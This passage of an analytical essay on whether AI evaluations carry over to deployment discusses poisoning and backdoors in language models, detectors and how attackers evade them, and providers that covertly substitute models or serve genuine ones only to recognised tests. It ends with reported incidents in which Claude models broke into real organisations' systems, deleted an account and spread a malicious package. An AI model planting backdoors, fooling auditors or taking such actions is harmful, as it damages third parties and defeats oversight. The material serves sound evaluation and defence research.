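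In another respect the example is too optimistic, because it assumes that triggers are as common in tests as in use. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that did their work correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents also sent the user's credentials to an attacker on at least 99.6% of requests, without telling the user. An evaluator who tested such an agent the year before would never encounter the trigger, however many prompts they ran, while a user the year after would encounter it in every conversation. Alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned agents from harmless ones trained in the same way.

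### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the attack impractical for large models because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the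 largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. After the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, rose by more than 200 points, where a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor more serious than producing gibberish on command. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

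The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on what the attacker wants. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their credential-stealing backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them much easier to catch.

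The figure of 250 may not apply directly to today's best models, because the largest model Souly and colleagues trained is far smaller, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in their tests. Still, their experiments undermine the idea that a huge training set dilutes the poison. A developer can be honest about a model's provenance and still be wrong, because it may not know what was in the data.

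### Backdoors that no auditor can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some models can contain backdoors that evaluators can't find even by inspecting the weights. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs as promised, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

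The dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key. For any input x, the key holder can quickly compute a very similar input x′ that h̃ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for two kinds of auditor.

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers. An attacker can backdoor any classifier against this auditor by adding a hidden check that flips the answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, the same cryptographic tool that protects software updates. To find even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ, the auditor would in effect have to forge a signature. Running more test prompts therefore doesn't help, though the proof assumes that the signature scheme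 is secure.

For an auditor with white-box access, who sees all the weights, the result is more surprising but narrower. It covers two simple designs with a random hidden layer: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to find a faint pattern in what looks like noise. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve either of two problems of this kind, Continuous Learning With Errors and sparse principal component analysis. Both assumptions are conjectures, and an efficient algorithm for either problem would void the corresponding guarantee.

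Neither theorem shows that anyone has hidden a backdoor in a large language model, and the white-box proofs don't cover such models. Researchers have since extended the theory. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a proof for one class of deep networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can only poison the training data. If training on labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, produces a model that recognises the trigger, then a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises it about as well. So an attacker can't use poisoning to teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for any defender to learn.

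Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theory. With a learnable secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised fresh triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attackers control the random numbers or the model itself, while Kaneko's control only the labels.

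The theorem is of limited help to evaluators because the defender needs examples of triggers, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko got around this for simple triggers by using an existing search method to propose candidates. This approach worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, needed more data for longer combinations, and mostly failed with ten strings.

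The evidence an evaluator needs therefore depends on who could have interfered with the weights. A determined evaluator has a reasonable chance of finding what was planted if the only plausible attackers are strangers who post text on the web. But if the developer itself is a suspect, inspecting the weights can never rule out tampering, and the evaluator needs evidence about how the training was done. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss proofs that a provider ran the training algorithm correctly, but these proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself and must also cover the random numbers used in it.

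### What detectors could do by late 2026

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and checks whether they affect the model's attention and output as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

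This is far better evidence than 3,000 clean prompts. For the type of backdoor the scanner was built to find, a clean scan would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.12%. But the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so even though it raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. It is also weaker on backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, and Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

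Haselhorst and colleagues assume nothing about the trigger or what it does. They take a public model that they trust and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator learns only the normal behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ sharply are suspicious, and so are prompts on related subjects. An auditor can read the prompts with the largest differences and guess the hidden behaviour.

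They tested this on 518 groups of prompts and scored the rankings from 0 to 1. On a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive love of Harry Potter, one version of the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. On a reconstructed sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because an arbitrary code word has few related subjects. The researchers had also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor with a less varied collection would find less evidence of a trigger.

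Khilar's method compares the fine-tuned weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect model. It looks for a token to which the suspect model has become unusually sensitive. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top candidate out of tens of thousands of tokens was part of the real trigger. However, these were small models, and Khilar also built attacks designed with knowledge of the method. The best of these hid the trigger from the method completely without weakening the backdoor.

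Such reversals seem likely to continue, because anyone who publishes a detector also tells attackers what to avoid. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one natural countermeasure against their own method and found that hiding the backdoor this way also weakened it. That is encouraging, but it is only one countermeasure. All three detectors also need the weights, so outsiders who can reach a closed model only through an API can't use them.

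### What a test of open weights can claim

The identity and integrity of an open-weight model are unusually easy to check on the day of release, and hard to rely on afterwards. Evaluators and readers can test the exact file the developer published, but anyone may then retrain it and share the result under a similar name. Pallakonda and colleagues trained ordinary public models to steal credentials, using a few thousand example conversations and LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

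A claim such as "this model refuses to help with weapons" is too broad for open weights. The evaluator can defend a claim about one exact file, run in a stated way. Claims about what the model can do are easier to defend than claims about what it refuses to do, because a demonstrated ability shows that the published weights can support it. Barnett and Thiergart describe such results as lower bounds, which can be far below what a model can do. In one of their examples, a test of software exploitation, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

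Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators of a closed model can do things that attackers can't, such as fine-tuning it for dangerous abilities. Evaluators lose that advantage once the weights are public, so it makes sense for them to tamper with the model before attackers do. They can train away its refusals, then measure what the model can do and how much data and computing the retraining took. A result such as "We removed the refusals with 200 examples" would be unwelcome to a developer, but it would still be informative after release, unlike a refusal rate. Such tests give only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because attackers have more time and may find a better method.

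People who adapt an open model take on part of the evaluator's job, since the original report no longer describes the model they are running. Few have the resources to repeat a full alignment evaluation. Comparing the model's responses to a modest set of safety prompts before and after adapting it takes far less work and would reveal large changes, though not a new backdoor.

### Whether planted backdoors are too rare to matter

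A sceptic can fairly object that these backdoors matter little outside the laboratory. Researchers planted the ones in the experiments above, and attackers often have easier options. Microsoft describes how someone can put ordinary malware in a model file so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. An attacker who can get a victim to load such a file has little reason to train a backdoor into the model. Malware in model files is a known problem with known remedies, and Microsoft scans prominent models on its own platform for it.

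The rarity of backdoors also makes screening less useful. Suppose that one public model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so a repository that scanned everything would spend most of its time investigating innocent publishers.

Backdoored models are publicly available, though many were released for research. The developers of the GAPERON models, which have up to 24 billion parameters, planted triggers during initial training that make the models switch language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that these triggers largely reuse the parts of the model that normally process language, so there may be no separate component for an inspector to find. Haselhorst and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5-7B, a widely available Chinese model, for political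 censorship. Prompts on the relevant subjects ranked above chance, at 0.54 and 0.30 on their two measures, compared with 0.16 for random order. Censorship by a developer differs from a backdoor planted by an intruder, but it poses much the same problem for an evaluator because it appears only on certain subjects, which a general test may never cover.

A lack of reported malicious cases would be weak evidence that none exist. Users rarely look for backdoors, and a good one leaves no trace in the tests they do run. According to Pallakonda and colleagues, models on public repositories collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how hard people have searched. Because poisoning takes few resources, there is some reason to expect more of it as agents gain access to passwords and money.

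The objection is strongest for a well-known developer that controls its own training and would suffer badly from a scandal. For such a developer, identity probably deserves more attention than provenance. Identity fails for ordinary commercial reasons, as it did with Maverick, and a developer can remove most of the doubt by stating exactly which checkpoint it tested and which one it released. Provenance matters more for an agent from an unknown publisher that will run with access to someone's files, because the publisher could have planted anything and can still easily get a good benchmark score.

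## Honest inference infrastructure

Most people who use or test a model reach it through someone else's server. Even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights, these people still have to trust that the server runs the stated model, at the stated precision and settings, for every request. The settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and penalties for repetition.

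A service can differ from the one in an evaluation report for several reasons, and only one of them involves dishonesty:

- Dishonest serving: the provider knowingly runs something other than what it advertises, usually to save money.
- Faulty serving: the provider means to run the stated model, but a bug or a misconfigured machine changes the answers.
- Unreported settings: the provider runs the stated model properly, with a legitimate setting that the report omits.

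Unreported settings, faults, and deliberate concealment by a provider may mislead a report's readers equally, but they need different remedies. Fuller reporting fixes the problem of unreported settings, and good monitoring should catch many faults, but neither helps much against a provider that wants to hide what it is doing.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) study dishonest serving, which they call model substitution. A provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, another company's model, or a compressed copy of the advertised one. They point out that a provider might also reroute requests because the advertised model is overloaded. That motive is more innocent, but the customer still doesn't get the model that the evaluators tested.

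### When one request in ten goes elsewhere

A provider doesn't have to replace a model completely. It can send a random share of requests to a substitute, which saves some money and is harder to notice. Cai and colleagues write the result as a mixture:

P_mixed(y | x) = p × P_spec(y | x) + (1 − p) × P_alt(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, "spec" is the specified model, "alt" is the substitute, and p is the share of requests that reach the specified model. Rates of harmful behaviour mix in the same way. Suppose that the tested model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, the substitute does so 5% of the time, and 10% of requests go to the substitute. Users then meet a rate of

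0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

When a substitute model handles a tenth of the traffic, the actual rate of harmful answers is almost six times the reported rate, and the substitute produces about 85% of those answers. Sending it just over 2% of requests would be enough to make the actual rate twice the reported one.

The calculation assumes that the substitute receives a typical sample of requests. If the provider diverted only simple questions that rarely lead to harm, the rate would rise less. The substitute could also be the more cautious model, in which case users would be safer than the report suggests.

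Whether evaluators notice depends on where they test. If they use the same service as customers and the provider picks requests at random, they will measure about 0.59%, which is correct for the service even though they attribute it to the wrong model. The error becomes dangerous when they test on the developer's servers but customers buy access from someone else, or when the provider handles the evaluators' requests differently.

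### Model Equality Testing

With an open-weight model, outsiders can check a service against the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, for the model to continue.
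2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from the reference weights on a trusted machine. The temperature is 1, so the answers vary.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token, or the same character if the service returns plain text.
4. The auditor compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples.
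5. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, the auditor repeatedly draws both samples from the reference weights. If the real gap is larger than almost all of these, the service is running something different.

Statisticians call the quantity in step 4 the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If k(z, z′) is the similarity of two answers and E is an average, then

MMD = E[k within the service's answers] + E[k within the reference answers] − 2 × E[k between the two]

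If answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at 15, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If the service runs the reference weights, answers from different sources should also agree at about 20 positions, and the MMD should be about zero.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. Comparing characters rather than tokens made the task harder, but the test still detected every swap between unrelated models. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, and power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

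The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model for one purpose slightly changes how it writes about other subjects, so an auditor can detect the retraining without knowing what it was for.

They then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each a single model from a single provider. The endpoints covered four Llama models and nine providers, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the auditors accepted both full and half precision as honest. The procedure would flag an honest endpoint at most 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain these failures. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's. One Perplexity endpoint was about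 as far from the real Llama-3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers. Fireworks AI mentioned caching, which reuses earlier answers, and Together AI mentioned quantization. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

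A failed audit shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or how this affects users. The flagged companies may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or misconfigured the settings. On a set of coding tasks, the MMD between two services predicted the gap in their accuracy only moderately well. The audit is good evidence that the infrastructure premise often fails for open models, but none of this work measured safety, so it doesn't show how much harm follows.

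### Audits that resemble ordinary use

A provider could easily notice someone sending the same Wikipedia fragment ten times. Substituting another model for only some requests also weakens the test. When Cai and colleagues let an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model answer 20% of requests, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest service.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, sends each to the service once, and generates 100 answers to each on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor scores each answer by how far down its tokens tend to fall in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the service's answer to each prompt among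 the 100 trusted ones by score. If both come from the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so across many prompts the ranks, scaled from 0 to 1, should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together suggest that the service is running a different model.

Zhu and colleagues scored each test by its average statistical power across every substitution share, from none to all. Against 4-bit copies of three small models, their rank test scored 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, compared with 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 for the MMD test. Both tests scored below 0.1 against 8-bit copies of two of those models, which is too low to be useful. When the "provider" secretly added instructions meant to remove the model's refusals, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. This is mildly reassuring for alignment evaluators, who would worry much more about those instructions than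 about 8-bit rounding. But the instructions were well-known jailbreaks, and a subtler one might be harder to detect.

Their audit of real services also produced a false alarm. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on one service in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service only 21% of the time.

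### Telling a substitute from an honest setting

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, so an auditor has no single honest reference to compare with. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed an audit to address this problem. They reason that an unusual setting makes all of a service's answers somewhat more or less likely under the stated model, while substituting another model for some requests adds a few answers that are very unlikely.

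The auditor runs the stated model's weights and gives every answer a score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s measures how unlikely the token was under the model, H is the average of that measure over the model's own choices, and σ² is its variance. An answer typical of the model scores near zero. The auditor picks the single temperature at which the whole batch's scores balance out around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than the stated model would usually produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

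The experiments, published in October 2026, used 143,955 responses. On 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the audit's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the audit detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges. The table shows how often the audit detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B.

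| Substitute | 10% of short answers | 10% of long answers | 5% of long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of a different design | 73% | 100% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% | 0% |

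The previous release is probably the most tempting substitute for a provider that already has it running, and it was by far the hardest to catch. For long answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes and the auditor sent 400 requests. Two releases that word their answers similarly may still differ in safety, because the developer may have fixed a serious fault between them. The 2% share that doubled the harmful rate in the earlier example is smaller than any share in these experiments.

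Mei and colleagues classified endpoints as honest using the providers' own metadata and documentation and a short check that the service obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the servers, so the false-alarm figures depend partly on trusting the providers. The researchers simulated the dishonest services by mixing responses. In their comparison on short answers, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected 10% substitution, but those tests had to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings, which their designers hadn't planned for.

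An auditor could easily accuse an honest provider. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of the configurations they counted as legitimate, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short answers. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones.

Suppose 10% of providers use the third-party version of the previous release for a tenth of their long answers, and one honest provider in ten adds a system prompt like that one. If a provider passes, the chance that it is substituting falls from 10% to about 3.7%. If it fails, the chance rises to only about 43%, so more than half of the providers that fail would be honest. An auditor should ask a flagged provider about its settings before alleging fraud, and providers could avoid much of the suspicion by publishing their settings.

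### Why closed models are harder to check

All these tests check a service against weights that the auditor can run. Outsiders have no such reference for Claude, GPT or Gemini. They can treat the developer's own service as the standard and compare a reseller with it, or they can compare the developer's service with its own earlier answers. Neither comparison shows what the developer is running. If a developer had served a substitute to everyone since release, both comparisons would find a match.

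Checking resellers is still useful. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that needs only the returned text and a trusted service. The auditor asks for random digits or strings. Each model deviates from randomness in its own way, so a classifier can learn which model produced a string. IRIS can also identify the likely substitute and estimate its share of the traffic.

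Experiments reported in July 2026 used 17 models accessed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, and simulated a dishonest provider by replacing 30% of one model's answers with another's. Among the 218 pairs of models that were different enough to audit, an audit using 80 requests detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The estimated share of replaced answers was typically within four percentage points of the true share. Another 54 pairs, many of them closely related models, were too hard to tell apart.

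The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how the substitute gives itself away. If a share q of its answers are ones that the stated model would almost never give, and the substitute handles a share ε of requests, then the chance of seeing at least one such answer in m requests is

1 − (1 − εq)^m

If a provider substitutes another model on 10% of requests, and half of the substitute's answers are recognisable, an auditor who sends 59 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one recognisable answer. Halving the substitution share roughly doubles the number of requests needed. If no single answer is recognisable and the substitute only shifts the averages, halving the share quadruples the number. A provider that substitutes a closely related model on a small share of requests can therefore greatly increase the number of requests an audit needs.

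Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model. They attribute this to real differences in compression and low-level software, which don't by themselves show whether a provider was dishonest. They also cite a study that found much stronger evidence of deception among shadow APIs, which resell access to other companies' models. About 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and one sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. An evaluator who tests a closed model through a cheap reseller should probably check the reseller first.

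Researchers are still looking for methods that work without access to a model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses trusted endpoints as its reference, and distinguishes a complete swap from mixed routing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services return, because many other methods require access that outsiders don't have. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses to use. It found that providers' system prompts caused text-based tests to wrongly flag honest services, while tool choices revealed the substitution in all 630 model pairs tested. These methods give outsiders more to compare, but they still need a trusted reference.

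Rerunning the developer's published benchmarks is a weak substitute for a reference. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the original scored 78.2%. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either. Models usually named their family and developer correctly, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were reliable, and a system prompt could often make them claim to be another model. Stronger evidence has to come from the provider, for example through secure hardware or cryptographic proofs.

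### Providers that recognise a test

The methods so far mostly assume that the provider treats an auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognises likely test prompts, answers those with the genuine model, and gives everyone else the substitute. Published benchmarks are especially vulnerable because the provider can read the questions.

If the provider in the earlier example recognised every test prompt, evaluators would measure a harmful rate of 0.1% while users encountered a rate of 0.59%, and extra runs would not reveal the difference. If it recognised 80% of them, the measured rate would be 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.49%, or about 0.2%. Evaluators might see this as a small, unexplained difference between laboratories rather than a sign of cheating.

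Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't reflect the cars' emissions in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software didn't detect a test.

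For AI services, the nearest thing to a road test is an audit with ordinary-looking prompts, which is one reason Zhu and colleagues use real conversations. Alignment evaluations are harder to disguise, because requests for help with crimes and elaborate stories about corrupt employers don't resemble normal traffic. With an open-weight model, evaluators can run these conspicuous tests on weights they control, then use ordinary prompts to check that the service runs the same weights. They can't do this with a closed model.

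The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect because the evidence against Volkswagen stayed in cars that investigators could buy and take apart. An AI provider keeps the servers and can change its routing between requests. No source here documents a major developer giving evaluators a different model in this way, so for these companies it remains a possibility to rule out. This problem also differs from a model's awareness of being tested, because in that case the evaluators at least have the right model.

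### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Users can get something different from what evaluators tested without anyone intending it. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic investigated and found three separate faults in its infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. On 12 September, Anthropic added to its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second fault had also affected Claude Opus 3. The company closed the incident on 17 September and published a technical account.

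None of this required a change to the weights. An evaluator who tested Claude in July would have had accurate results, but they wouldn't have described the service some users got in August. An outsider who tested it in August might have attributed server errors to the model.

The faults are also a reason not to rely on the developer's inside knowledge. Anthropic had the weights, the servers and the logs, yet it admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults were intermittent and initially looked like normal variation. The company was running Claude on three hardware platforms, so an in-house test on one would provide little evidence about a fault on another. The complaints were about quality and don't show whether Claude also became less safe.

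### Whether small serving differences affect safety

Much of the evidence about serving concerns quality, which even ordinary technical choices can affect greatly. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on several inference engines, which are programs that load a model and generate text. They kept the prompts, hardware and decoding settings the same as far as the engines allowed, and set the temperature to zero. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems on the reference engine and 61.9% on another engine, Ollama.

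Most of the largest gaps came from hidden defaults. Ollama inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt and applied an unrequested repetition penalty. Turning off the penalty alone raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. After Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults, differences in rounding and in the order of calculations still changed some answers, but did not consistently make them better or worse.

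They also measured safety, though much more briefly. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to get models to comply with harmful requests, the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. That could easily change which of two models looks safer. But the result is for one small model, which also had the largest quality gap in the study, so it may well be an extreme case.

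Readers can rarely check whether such a difference affected a published result. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the inference engine. Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers report the engine and its version, the precision, and the settings. For a commercial service, where much of this is hidden, researchers should at least give the date and recognize that the result may not last.

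*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching affects safety results. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. In tests on three small models, batching appeared to change 0.51% of safety results under automated scoring, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary tasks. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misclassified.

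A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than ability. The share of safety results that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases. With ordinary software, 22 changed again, but none did with software designed to give the same result at any batch size. Batch size therefore seems to be the cause in these cases, and operators can remove its effect by using that software.

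The evidence on safety is thin. Kadadekar's corrected rate depends on one reviewer and models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and neither study tested a frontier model. The results do suggest that how much a small serving difference matters depends on what an evaluator claims. A change in 0.16% of answers would hardly affect a benchmark score, but it is larger than the 0.1% harmful rate in the earlier example. An evaluator who reports a rate that low should measure it on the engine, precision and batch settings that users will get.

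## A trusted system prompt

Even if a server runs the tested weights at the tested settings, the model can behave differently for users than it did in testing, because the operator can rewrite the system prompt at any time. A new prompt takes effect at once and doesn't change the weights, so comparing model files would not reveal it.

Trusting a system prompt involves two assumptions:

- Match: the prompt used in deployment is the one that evaluators used.
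- Truth: what the prompt tells the model about its situation is correct.

Mismatches between the tested and deployed system prompts usually arise after the test, when somebody edits the prompt. Evaluators can also put false statements in the prompt during the test, deliberately or by mistake.

### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

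xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that someone had circumvented it, and promised further checks on what its employees could change. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

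In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If so, a reviewer can't reliably predict what a new instruction will do by reading it, and someone has to rerun the safety tests on the new version as well as control who may edit the prompt.

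A test of Grok from April 2025 would have applied again once xAI reversed the May change, but not during the hours in between. Regular spot checks would help only a little. If a bad prompt stays live for six hours, an evaluator who checks at one random moment each week has about a 4% chance of catching it, and one who checks at a random moment each day has a 25% chance. Users noticed the May change quickly because the answers were absurd, but they could have taken much longer to notice an instruction to be lenient toward one company's products.

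Publishing the system prompts lets outsiders test each new version, though they have to trust that the server uses the published text. Evaluators can also depend less on any single prompt by testing several, including hostile ones, but their results cover only the prompts they tried, and an operator can still write a different one.

### Four incidents that began with a false statement

In July 2026, Anthropic found in its evaluation logs that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three cases. Anthropic found a fourth in August and published a longer assessment in September. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

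Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". The evaluators told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the environments. The evaluators did not specify in any of the prompts which systems were in scope. Anthropic counted seven runs in which models attacked real systems, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

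The four models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, which accounted for four of the seven runs, recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name was nearly the same as the fictional one's and it could reach the company from the exercise network. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

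Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's live database.

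An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its target machine when the machine shut down automatically. The model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. When it recognised a real company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

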